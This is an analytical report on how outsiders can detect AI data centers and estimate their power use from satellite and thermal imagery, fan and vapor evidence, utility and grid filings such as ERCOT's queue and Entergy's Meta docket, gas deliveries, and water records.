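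In September 2026, a larger test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues), compared seven pretrained image models on 18,756 Sentinel images, each covering 600 m by 600 m. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers. F1 is an average of the share of images the model labeled "data center" that really showed one and the share of all data centers that it found. This type of average stays low if either share is low.

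That result is surprisingly good for images at 10 m per pixel, which are too coarse to show generators or fans. The models presumably relied on the size and surroundings of the buildings. They did much worse on substations, scoring below 40% for both the transmission and distribution types, which look nearly identical at that resolution.

The test was easier than a real search because every image was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, such as an airport, a solar farm, a wastewater plant or a data center, and the model had to decide which type it was. The types did not include warehouses and ordinary factories, which would be the main source of false alarms in a real search. The Federation of American Scientists still regards automated detection of data centers as mostly conceptual.

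### Why small data centers look ordinary

Clymer's four misses make sense given how cooling equipment changes with size. *How to Catch a GPU* compares typical cooling equipment at three scales with its use in other American commercial buildings.

| Facility power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Only 3% of commercial buildings of 18,500 m² or less have a cooling tower |
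| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices; central chillers serve 19% of commercial floor space |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | 43% of commercial buildings have packaged units of this kind |

Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A building of roughly 2,000 m² can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a row of tall towers beside a building that small would be conspicuous. The same equipment would attract less attention at a big factory or office complex, because 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower. At 1 MW, a few rooftop chillers are unremarkable on a building of almost any size. At 0.1 MW, the data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling equipment looks like a shop's.

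Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures and look at a building from the side, but this doesn't help much if the equipment is the same as a supermarket's.

The threshold is a limit on power, and the amount of computing possible within it keeps growing. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 10,000 for 10 MW. At the ratio that Epoch AI projects for the fifth Omaha building in 2028, 10 MW of IT power would support about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

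## Using heat and moving fans to tell whether a site is running

The number of cooling towers shows how much heat a site could release, but the towers look much the same before and after the servers start. Since a data center must release nearly all its electricity as heat, an observer can look for that heat to tell whether the site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones for this. Detection is harder from orbit because most of the heat leaves in a form that satellites can barely detect.

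### What a thermal camera measures

All objects emit infrared radiation, and warmer objects emit more. According to eoPortal's *Thermal imaging*, satellites measure this radiation in two bands, mid-wave (3 to 5 µm) and long-wave (8 to 14 µm), because the atmosphere absorbs little of it in them. Air that absorbs little radiation in a band also emits little, so the hot air leaving a chiller is almost transparent to the camera, which mainly records the surfaces behind it, such as roofs, coils and fan housings. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes the same distinction for cities, where satellites measure the temperature of surfaces rather than of the air people feel.

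The extra radiation from a warm surface is:

extra radiation = ε × σ × area × (T⁴ − T₀⁴)

Here T is the temperature of the surface and T₀ that of its surroundings, both in kelvins. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect emitter, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Take 1,000 m² of cooling equipment at 310 K (37 °C) with surroundings at 300 K and an emissivity of 0.95:

0.95 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 1,000 × (310⁴ − 300⁴) ≈ 61,000 W

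If the site rejects 100 MW of heat, the extra radiation is 0.06% of the total. Moving air carries away most of the rest, partly as water vapor if the site has cooling towers. Without evaporation, and with exhaust air 10 K warmer than the intake air, the fans would have to move about 8,300 cubic meters of air per second. If the load doubled and the fans moved twice as much air, the exhaust would be no warmer, and the surfaces might look about the same from above.

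A satellite can still detect 61 kW of extra radiation if its pixels are small enough. A pixel records the combined radiation of everything inside it, so a large pixel averages the warm patch with cooler ground. The table shows the effect for four instruments, assuming the patch falls inside a single pixel of the first three.

| Instrument | Pixel width | Apparent warming |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS, enhanced data | 500 m | 0.04 K |
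| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 1 K |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 2 K |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 10 K, in about 80 pixels |

If the patch straddled four Landsat pixels equally, each would warm by only about 0.25 K.

### Sun, wind, cloud and metal

On a sunny day, building surfaces are 20 to 35 °C hotter than grass, according to the writer Masley. That is two to three times the warming in the example, so an idle warehouse at noon can easily look hotter than a busy data center's cooling equipment.

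Other conditions can hide heat. Wind cools the equipment, and bare metal can look colder than it is because it has a low emissivity. Evaporation cools the surfaces of a cooling tower, so on a hot, dry afternoon they may be no warmer than the air even when the tower is at full load. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared. *HeatCast* (2026), a collection of Landsat temperatures for 124 American cities, takes the least cloudy image of each month and tries up to twenty others before marking the month as missing.

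Night images remove the direct effect of the sun, and by just before dawn roofs and paving have lost much of the heat they stored. A cooling yard that is still 10 K warmer than its surroundings probably has a heat source. With repeated passes, an analyst can also compare the equipment's temperature with readings from before the site opened and with similar buildings on the same night. These comparisons also reduce the effect of calibration errors. *HeatMat* (2026) found that simulated surface temperatures for a district of Detroit followed the same pattern as a Landsat image but differed in absolute value, which it attributed to missing corrections in the image.

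### Free sensors and a commercial one

Landsat images are free and go back decades. The thermal data have a resolution of 100 m but are published on a 30 m grid, which makes buildings look sharper without adding detail. According to Friedland (2026), Landsat 8 passes at 10:12 a.m. local time, when the sun has already started to heat the roofs, and returns every 16 days, or every 8 with Landsat 9.

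*Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) reports that ECOSTRESS, an instrument on the International Space Station, has 70 m pixels and returns about every four days. The station passes over a given place at varying times of day, so ECOSTRESS takes some of its images at night. A large cooling yard would stand out in the night images, but an analyst couldn't distinguish individual rows of chillers.

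The British company SatVu sells much sharper images. The World Meteorological Organization lists a launch date of March 30, 2026, for SatVu's second satellite, HotSat-2, and an orbit that crosses the equator at noon local time. The satellite also crosses around midnight, which is a better time to look at data centers. SatVu says HotSat-2 works in the mid-wave band, where reflected sunlight can contaminate daytime readings.

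SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (January 2026) that its 3.5 m images show when a data center goes live, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and that its monitoring works regardless of weather. The monitoring cannot work through thick cloud, however. SatVu also had no working satellite when it made these claims. Its first had failed about six months into its mission, more than two years before HotSat-2 came into service (Payload, *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*).

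HotSat-2's first published images show two refineries and a gas plant. SatVu states in *First light, real insight* (2026) that it photographed a Cuban refinery in operation two days before the government announced that the plant was producing fuel. The announcement supports the claim that the satellite's images can show whether a plant is running. SatVu also describes the Gorgon gas plant in Australia as running at 50% of capacity, but gives no method or production figures for checking that estimate. The company has also published an image of a computing site, a bitcoin mine in Texas, which it interprets as showing active and dormant parts, but it gives no power readings to confirm this (SatVu, 2025).

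None of this is an independent test on AI data centers, and the Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging of them to future research. It is still plausible that HotSat-2 can detect the start of operations, as claimed, because this requires only a clear change in equipment that the satellite can resolve. The images are best suited to known sites because each covers only 16 km², and covering a country of 500,000 km² once would take more than 31,000 images.

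### Studies of heat around data centers

Researchers have mostly studied surface temperature to learn how data centers affect their neighbors, but their measurements also test whether outsiders can detect the servers' heat.

In the largest study, a March 2026 preprint titled *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues used MODIS, a NASA satellite instrument, to examine 8,472 data centers outside dense urban areas. They compared the monthly surface temperature at each site with its average over the five years before the site opened. They found an average rise of 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C, and an average rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away.

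These results are poor evidence of heat from servers. Masley points out that the study has no comparison with other new buildings. If roofs and paving are 20 °C warmer than the grass they replaced, and they cover 25,000 m² (a tenth) of a 500 m pixel, they raise the pixel's average by 2 °C, whatever is inside the buildings.

Masley also calculates how much waste heat could warm the ground. If all the heat from a 100 MW data center reached the ground within 1.6 km, it would supply about 12.5 W per square meter. Ground loses at least 10 W more per square meter for each degree it warms, so its temperature would rise by at most about 1.25 °C, less than the 1.5 °C the preprint reports at that distance. Masley thinks only 2 to 5% of the heat would reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

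Most of the sites are also much smaller than 100 MW. Judge (2026) puts them at around 10 to 20 MW in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute. At 15 MW, Masley's upper limit falls to about 0.2 °C.

The temperature jumps in the month when a data center opens, and this is still unexplained. Construction should warm a site gradually, and operators usually install servers over months or years, so neither accounts for a sudden jump. Masley suspects that the opening dates are unreliable, but random errors in the dates would make the warming look more gradual. A fault in the data processing seems at least as likely.

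A smaller investigation by the journalists of Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, has a better design. The journalists compared Landsat images of the site of a 12 MW data center in Pando, Uruguay, from before it existed (2000 to 2013) and after it opened (2017 to 2025). They used two nearby warehouses without industrial cooling as controls and a statistical model to account for vegetation and built-up surfaces. The site warmed by 2.1 °C relative to its surroundings. The model attributed about 0.2 °C of this to background trends, 1.6 °C to replacing vegetation with buildings and paving, and 0.32 °C to running the data center.

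The last figure is physically plausible, since about 320 m² of equipment 10 K warmer than its surroundings would produce the same rise in one Landsat pixel. But the investigation puts the probability of a chance result below one in a billion, which is far too confident. The 32,861 temperature readings come from one data center and two warehouses, so any other lasting difference between the three sites, such as a change of roofing, could affect the result. Even if the estimate is right, it averages nine years of operation, so it can't be used to tell whether the servers were running on a given day.

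Friedland (2025), a University of Wisconsin–Madison poster, shows an Atlanta data center that looks warmer than its surroundings in Landsat data. The poster has no control or comparison over time, so the roof could account for the difference.

Instruments on the ground can measure the hot air directly. ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how Arizona State University researchers drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, with capacities of 36 to 169 MW. The cooling equipment blew out air 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. Air downwind of the sites was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most 2.2 °C warmer. The researchers could measure the effect up to about 500 m away.

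Air also warms as it passes over hot roofs and parking lots, so some of the difference may not come from the servers. Still, an observer with a car could repeat the measurement at night without the operator's consent if a public road runs close enough.

### Turning fans and visible vapor

Sharp satellite photographs in ordinary colors can also show that a site is running. Many satellites record the red, green and blue parts of an image a fraction of a second apart. When software combines them, stationary objects line up, but a turning fan's blades are in a different position in each color and leave colored streaks. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, uses these streaks and vapor above the cooling towers as evidence that particular buildings are operating.

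A streak is good evidence that a fan was turning when the satellite passed, but it doesn't show how fast. Suppose a fan has eight identical blades and the satellite records the colors 0.1 seconds apart. At 75 revolutions per minute, the fan turns by exactly one blade spacing between colors, so the blades line up and the fan looks still. At 90 revolutions per minute, it looks the same as at 15.

The number of turning fans is also a poor guide to the load. A fan's airflow is roughly proportional to its speed, but its power use rises with the cube of the speed. Ten fans at half speed therefore move as much air as five at full speed for about a quarter of the power, so an operator with a half-empty building has a good reason to run all its fans slowly. Engineers also run fans when they test a new building, before any servers are working.

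Vapor is better evidence of heat. It forms when warm, moist air from a cooling tower mixes with colder air and some of the water condenses into droplets. A thick plume usually means that warm water is reaching the tower, although the heat may come from electric heaters, which engineers sometimes use to test cooling systems. The absence of a plume proves little, because a tower at full load may produce no visible vapor in hot, dry weather, and dry coolers and air-cooled chillers never do.

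### From heat to megawatts

Government laboratories have tried for decades to measure the output of industrial sites from their cooling towers. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, describe a program that Savannah River National Laboratory helped develop for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which wanted to monitor suspected weapons plants. It starts from a thermal image of the opening around the fan:

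1. Correct the apparent temperature in the image to estimate the real temperature of the exhaust air.
2. Guess the temperature of the water entering the tower.
3. Calculate how much the tower would cool that water in the current weather, and how warm the exhaust air would be.
4. Adjust the guess until the calculated exhaust temperature matches the image.
5. Calculate the rate of heat release from the changes in the air or water.

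The first step is difficult enough to be the subject of a dissertation, Montanaro's *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009). The analyst must also know or estimate the weather and the flow of water, and must supply the airflow if the fans are on. If the fans are off, the program calculates the airflow from buoyancy and wind. Aleman and Garrett note that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with warm water circulating and the fans off, so stationary fans do not prove that a site is idle.

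Outsiders can also estimate a cooling tower's heat output from images of its visible plume. *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images* (Sobecki, 2023) tested a model for this against measured power output and found average errors of 6 to 12%, depending on the weather data. That is much better than Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for capacity, but the method needs a visible plume and good local weather data. Measurements from images can also be inaccurate. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, on a nuclear plant in Georgia, found that plume volumes estimated from camcorder images were typically 20 to 30% larger than simulated volumes, and in one case twice as large.

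Power use is even harder to estimate at air-cooled data centers, because they have no plume and the heat they release depends on both the temperature and the flow of the exhaust air. A satellite measures neither directly. At a flow of 8,300 cubic meters per second, the range of exhaust temperatures in the Arizona study corresponds to about 80 to 140 MW. If an operator or utility supplied a few months of meter readings, an analyst could calibrate the thermal images of that site and perhaps later recognize when it was running at half load. Without such readings, power estimates from thermal images of an air-cooled site deserve little trust.

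A gas turbine is easier to detect because its exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, and thermal imaging flights over xAI's Memphis site could pick out turbines that were running. Even at such a site, heat cannot reveal the brief rises and falls in power during a training run. If 100 MW of chips stopped for a full second, the temperature of a cooling loop holding 1,000 tonnes of water would change by only about 0.02 °C.

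## What utility filings, grid requests and power contracts show

A data center's electric meter measures its load much better than any thermal image can, but usually only the operator and the utility can read it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on utility filings, grid requests and power contracts. This paperwork can start years before a site opens, and many of the data centers in the early documents are never built.

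### From inquiry to meter

A large new customer needs the utility's agreement, and often new lines and transformers, before it can draw power. The process differs between utilities but usually leaves these records:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Someone asked whether the utility could supply a certain load, perhaps before choosing a site |
| Interconnection request | A developer formally asked to connect a load of a given size at a given place |
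| Load study | Engineers modeled whether the grid could carry the load and what upgrades it would need |
| Signed service contract | The customer accepted terms for buying the power |
| Energized substation | The site can draw power, up to some limit |
| Metered use | The site drew this much power over a given period |

Filings and requests that come before a power contract show only what the customer plans to do. A contract is much stronger evidence because it usually commits the customer to pay for new equipment or a minimum amount of power, though the customer can still build late or use less power than agreed. An energized substation is evidence that the site has power capacity, but only metered use shows that the site is operating.

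### The queue in Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, publishes the total load at each stage of its process. The April 2026 figures come from ERCOT (2026), and the shares are calculated from them.

| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
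| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

The largest category is the least informative because it includes both projects that haven't given ERCOT enough information to start a review and capacity that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve.

ERCOT's large load queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, as Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports. By June 2026 it had reached about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to an ERCOT presentation (2026). The data center share alone is about 21 times the facility power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database and about five times the Texas grid's record demand, which ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* gives as 85.5 GW.

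Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests. Energy Central, summarizing the Latitude Media article, describes many requests as "phantom" loads from large cloud companies that are considering several sites. If a company wants one 500 MW data center and applies in five places, the queues grow by 2,500 MW. If those places are in different grid regions, no single operator can see all the duplicates, and an analyst who adds up the regional totals counts the same project five times. Other requests are speculative, such as when a developer has no tenant but hopes that a place in the queue will attract one.

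ERCOT has started to filter the requests through a new process called Batch Zero, which studies large loads together and sets financial and technical conditions for projects of 75 MW or more. Utility Dive reports that about 44 GW of projects qualified in the territory of Oncor, a Texas utility with a pipeline of nearly 300 GW. Some of the other 85% may be real projects that are too early to qualify, but the full pipeline would have been far too high as a forecast of construction in the next few years.

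Official forecasts can contain the same error. In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast for peak demand in 2032 was 368 GW, with more than 250 GW of it from large-load projects. ERCOT confirmed in an August 2026 presentation that the way it classifies requests in Batch Zero affects its load forecast. Because the forecast is based partly on the queue, it isn't independent evidence that the queue is realistic.

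Even an approved connection is a poor guide to how much power a site uses. ERCOT's operational overview for June 2026 lists 8,926 MW of large loads with approval to energize, but the sum of each load's highest consumption during the month was only 3,966 MW, or 44%. The loads probably peaked at different times, so their combined draw at any one moment was probably lower still. The 5.9 GW in the table is higher because it uses each load's all-time peak. Some of these customers may still be installing servers, and others may have requested more power than they need. Bitcoin miners, which also count as large loads, often cut back when electricity is expensive.

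lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unsigned website that turns ERCOT's slides into a dataset, notes that the only public record of ERCOT's large-load queue consists of aggregate figures. These figures don't show where any individual data center is.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August 2026 that could produce more specific records. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it covers 250 to 300 projects with a combined load of about 200 GW, and a separate request for information extends to computing sites of 25 MW or more that are not yet energized. Pillsbury advises developers to have evidence ready on matters such as site control, ownership, load forecasts, water use and cooling technology. These records would be very useful to outside observers if Texas published them site by site, but it may not. ERCOT planned to finish the audit in December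 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

### Entergy's case for Meta in Louisiana

Regulators' files are often more useful than queues because they concern particular projects. A regulated utility that wants to build power plants for a new customer usually has to justify the cost to a state commission. The commission opens a docket, which is a file of applications, testimony and decisions, and the public can read much of it.

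In docket U-37425 of the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the utility Entergy Louisiana asked for permission to build generation and transmission for Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish. The docket's title refers to Meta only as "a Single Customer" in North Louisiana and omits the size of its load.

The public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, expert testimony in the commission's docket, identifies the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. It also describes three combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat of gas turbines to generate more electricity, and various transmission facilities. But it leaves blank the number of megawatts the data center would need.

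In August 2025, Entergy reached a settlement with the staff of the Louisiana Public Service Commission, Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association. Entergy Louisiana submitted part of the material in its *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) under seal as "Highly Sensitive Protected Material", a protection utilities typically use for prices, contract terms and the customer's load. Commissioners then discussed the case in an open session, and the discussion takes up pages 5 to 93 of the commission's transcript (2025).

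Louisiana regulators approved the settlement on August 20 over objections from environmental, consumer and industrial groups. The three plants have a capacity of 754 MW each, or 2,262 MW in total, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025).

The plants' capacity gives an outsider a way to estimate the missing number. If they had to cover the whole load and a 15% reserve, the load would be:

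2,262 MW ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1,970 MW

This estimate depends on two assumptions, the size of the reserve and an exact match between the new plants and the customer's needs. The result would be about 2,400 MW if Entergy could also commit 500 MW from its existing plants, and about 1,530 MW if it intended 500 MW of the new capacity for other customers. The public record therefore supports an estimate of around 2 GW, give or take perhaps several hundred megawatts. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a 2 GW facility would have about 1,670 MW of IT power, a third more than Colossus 2 had in late November 2026.

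Filings continued after approval. In January 2026 two opponents, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, filed a *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* and also asked for a review of whether Entergy had acted prudently. A Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026) transcript shows that the case was on the agenda again that February. Opponents' filings are useful because opponents have a reason to find facts that the utility would rather leave out. Financing documents may also help with attribution if they show that the building's owner and the buyer of its electricity are different companies.

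The docket is good evidence of Hyperion's location, its planned scale and Meta's involvement, but it can't establish that the chips have arrived. The buyer named in an electricity contract may be a cloud company or a landlord rather than the AI developer. Epoch AI notes that AI developers' arrangements to rent computing at a given data center are often secret.

### Power purchases and transmission plans

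A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a generator's output. Companies often announce these deals, but the generator can be far from any data center, and the contract may not specify which sites it is for. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The reactor's capacity of about 835 MW doesn't show how much power any one Microsoft site uses. Solar contracts are even easier to misread, because a solar farm rated at 100 MW might average 25 MW over a year and supplies nothing at night, while the data center keeps running.

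Transmission plans are better for locating sites. They often identify the substation that needs expanding, its voltage and the date when the customer wants power. Epoch AI uses announcements of new loads from MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, and many of those loads turned out to be large data centers. However, a plan may cover several customers, and engineers leave room for growth, so the planned capacity can exceed what one data center uses.

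### Comparing sources at Colossus 1

xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis shows how utility records and images can correct each other. Besides the planned 150 MW substation, the labels that Memphis Light, Gas and Water put on its July 2024 image show an existing one of 8 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one, and had requested another 150 MW.

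| Basis | Date | Grid supply (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's labels on the image | July 2024 | 8 + 150 = 158 |
| Supply in place, per the utility | May 2025 | 8 + 142 = 150 |
| The same, with the further request | May 2025 | 150 + 150 = 300 |
| Utility's labels, plus a third substation judged by its size | October 2025 image | 8 + 150 + 150 = 308 |

The last two totals differ by less than 3%. The new substation probably supplied 142 MW instead of 150 because the utility had allotted xAI 150 MW in total and the old substation already provided 8 MW. An image can suggest a substation's size but not how much power the utility has allotted to the customer.

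All four totals are capacities. The utility's phrase "is receiving" appears to refer to the power it had made available rather than to metered use. The totals also leave out the power xAI generated at the site, where aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025.

The number of chips provides a rough check. If the site's reported 200,000 GPUs were all H100s, scaling up the earlier calculation for 100,000 chips would give a facility capacity of about 348 MW. Using the 8.4 kW that a server actually reached in training, the peak would be about 287 MW. The full 300 MW grid supply would cover only the lower figure, and the 150 MW available in May 2025 would cover neither. Anyone who took the utility's May figure as the data center's size could easily have been wrong by a factor of two.

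### Measuring actual use

Several kinds of data go beyond capacity and say something about consumption:

| Evidence | Typical time resolution | Can it isolate one site? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's customer meter | 15 minutes to an hour | Yes, but outsiders rarely get the data |
| Regional load | An hour | Only a site that is large for its region |
| Federal surveys | A month to a year | Only if the agency publishes individual answers |
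| Gas deliveries | A day | Yes, if the site has its own delivery point |
| Voltage sensors in homes | Seconds or less | No |

An investigator with the utility's cooperation could search its meter records for loads that stay high day and night. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that data centers share this pattern with cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and telephone exchanges. A utility will certainly notice a steady 10 MW load, but it can't identify the load as an AI data center from its size and flatness alone. A 100 kW site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

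The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes hourly electricity demand for each grid operator's area. In June 2026, demand on ERCOT's grid ranged from 47,390 to 82,772 MW. The 174 MW cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 0.2% of that peak, and ordinary weather-driven changes in demand would hide it. A 1 GW data center would be much easier to notice in the area of a small utility that normally supplies 2 GW overnight. Even there, an analyst would need to rule out a new factory as the cause of the increase, and the data might omit power generated and used on site.

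Federal surveys could in principle cover every site. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. In early 2024 the agency tried to make miners report their electricity use, but it withdrew the survey after a lawsuit. In 2026 it began a pilot study of energy use at data centers in Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia. A mandatory survey would be a good check on estimates of the national total, but it would not help anyone monitor a particular site if the EIA published only totals, as statistical agencies usually do with companies' answers.

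### Distorted voltage in nearby homes

Grid voltage should follow a smooth wave, which repeats 60 times a second in the United States. Power supplies that convert alternating current to direct current can draw current unevenly and add smaller waves at multiples of that frequency, called harmonics. Engineers summarize the effect as total harmonic distortion:

distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

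V₁ is the voltage of the main wave, and the other terms are the voltages of the harmonics. If the fifth harmonic is 4% of the main wave, the seventh is 3%, and the rest are negligible, then the distortion is 5%.

Whisker Labs, which sells plug-in sensors that detect electrical fire hazards, collects power quality readings from hundreds of thousands of American homes. In December 2024, Bloomberg compared these readings with the locations of data centers and found that more than three-quarters of those showing highly distorted power came from within 50 miles of significant data center activity. Commonwealth Edison, the utility for the Chicago area, questioned the accuracy of Whisker Labs' claims and the assumptions behind them.

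It is doubtful that the readings could identify a data center. Data centers and homes with sensors both cluster near cities. If 70% of sensors were within 50 miles of a data center, finding 75% of the bad readings there would be only weak evidence of a link. Solar inverters, car chargers, factory motors and appliances in the home also produce harmonics. The wiring between a data center and a house can amplify some frequencies and weaken others, so the worst reading may not come from the closest home. A sensor at the data center's grid connection would be far more informative, but installing one would require the operator's or the utility's consent.

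### When the site makes its own power

When a site generates its own power behind the meter, much of the evidence is in the records of gas suppliers and air-quality regulators rather than the utility's. Gas turbines need air permits and a steady supply of fuel. Interstate pipelines in the United States must post the quantities they schedule for delivery at each point every day, so the approximate fuel use of a site with its own delivery point can be public. Pipelines that operate within a single state, as many do in Texas, often publish much less.

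Suppose a site generates 100 MW for a full day with turbines that turn 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity. One megawatt-hour equals 3.412 million British thermal units (MMBtu), the usual unit for gas in the United States, so the site needs:

100 MW × 24 hours ÷ 0.35 × 3.412 ≈ 23,400 MMBtu

An analyst who saw that delivery but didn't know the turbines' efficiency could estimate their average output at between 86 MW, if they were 30% efficient, and 114 MW, if they were 40% efficient. That range is narrower than Epoch AI's cooling model usually allows, and it estimates actual use. But the quantity a pipeline schedules can differ from the quantity that flows, and a delivery point may also serve other customers.

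A daily total also doesn't show changes during the day. If the site has a grid connection as well, neither record is enough alone, because the operator could switch from the grid to its turbines, and the utility's meter would fall to zero while every chip kept running.

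## What water records show about cooling load

A site that switches from the grid to its own turbines still has to get rid of the chips' heat, and many data centers do this by evaporating water. If a city utility supplies the water, it meters the amount used, so the water bill can be evidence that the site is running even when its electricity records are incomplete. However, the volume of water is a good guide to the amount of heat only for some cooling systems.

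### How much water a megawatt evaporates

Evaporating 1 kg of water at ordinary outdoor temperatures takes about 2.45 MJ of heat. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so removing that much heat by evaporation alone takes:

3.6 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 1.47 kg, or about 1.47 liters

A site that gives off 100 MW of heat releases 2.4 million kWh a day. Removing all of it by evaporation would use about 3,500 cubic meters of water, or 0.93 million US gallons.

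The site has to take in more water than it evaporates. Minerals stay behind when water evaporates, so the operator regularly drains some of the water to stop them from building up. Suppose the operator lets the minerals reach C times their concentration in the fresh water. The minerals leave only with the drained water, so the site must take in C times as much water as it drains. The intake also equals the evaporated water plus the drained water, which gives:

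water taken in = water evaporated × C ÷ (C − 1)

The 100 MW site takes in about 4,700 cubic meters of water a day if C is 4, and about 7,100 if C is 2.

Published water figures can refer to withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, or to consumption, which is the part it doesn't return, most of which evaporates. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft withdrew 13.3 billion liters across the company and consumed 8.2 billion, or 62% of that (Microsoft, 2026).

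### From a water bill to a heat load

An analyst can run the calculation backward:

heat load = water withdrawn × (1 − 1/C) ÷ (1.47 × hours × share of heat removed by evaporation)

With water in liters, the result is in kilowatts. Take a bill for 100,000 cubic meters over 30 days. The answer depends heavily on what the analyst assumes:

| Assumption | Heat load |
|---|---|
| C is 4 and evaporation removes all the heat | 71 MW |
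| C is 2 instead | 47 MW |
| C is 4, but a fifth of the water goes to lawns and bathrooms | 57 MW |
| C is 4, but dry coolers remove half the heat | 142 MW |
| C is 4, but the site also uses an equal volume of reclaimed water that is not on the bill | 142 MW |

Reclaimed water is treated wastewater, and it may come from a different supplier than drinking water. Non-potable water made up 99% of the water Microsoft's Singapore data centers withdrew, so an observer who saw only their drinking-water bill would miss nearly all of the water they withdrew.

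Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that in July 2026 Microsoft published electricity and water figures for each location for the first time. These data make a real test possible. The last column below shows the average heat load an analyst would infer by assuming that all the water evaporated and removed all the heat.

| Location | Average electricity use (MW) | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Inferred load (MW) |
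|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39 | 423 | 33 |
| Phoenix | 109 | 981 | 76 |
| Quincy, Washington | 158 | 1,292 | 100 |
| Des Moines | 246 | 264 | 21 |
| Dublin | 149 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Jakarta | 2.5 | 84 | 6.5 |

The inferred load is within a factor of 1.6 of the true figure in Singapore, Phoenix and Quincy. It is 12 times too low in Des Moines, more than 100 times too low in Dublin and 2.6 times too high in Jakarta. Even the close estimates may be partly circular, because where Microsoft lacks water data, it estimates withdrawal from electricity use and the type of cooling, and it doesn't identify those sites.

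These differences extend beyond Microsoft. The Alliance for Water Efficiency's *AWE Data Center Presentation* (2026) cites thousandfold differences in water consumption per kilowatt-hour. The ratio can also change at a single site. Microsoft (2026) reports that better operation improved the water efficiency of its Phoenix data centers by 23% in one year. An analyst using the previous year's ratio could have mistaken the water savings for a fall in load.

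### West Des Moines in July 2022

The best-known link between a water record and a training run comes from West Des Moines, Iowa. In *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*, O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Microsoft's data centers there took in about 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed in May 2023 that the company had built the supercomputer for GPT-4 in Iowa.

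The volume came from the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works, and there is little reason to doubt it. The report also puts it at about 6% of the district's water, which is harder to reconcile with later data. That share implies that the whole district used 6.2 million gallons a day in July 2022. Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025) gives utility figures showing that Microsoft used 68.5 million gallons in 2024, or 2.62% of the total, which implies a district average of 7.1 million gallons a day. July use should be above average because people water their lawns, so either demand grew quickly between 2022 and 2024 or the two percentages are shares of different totals.

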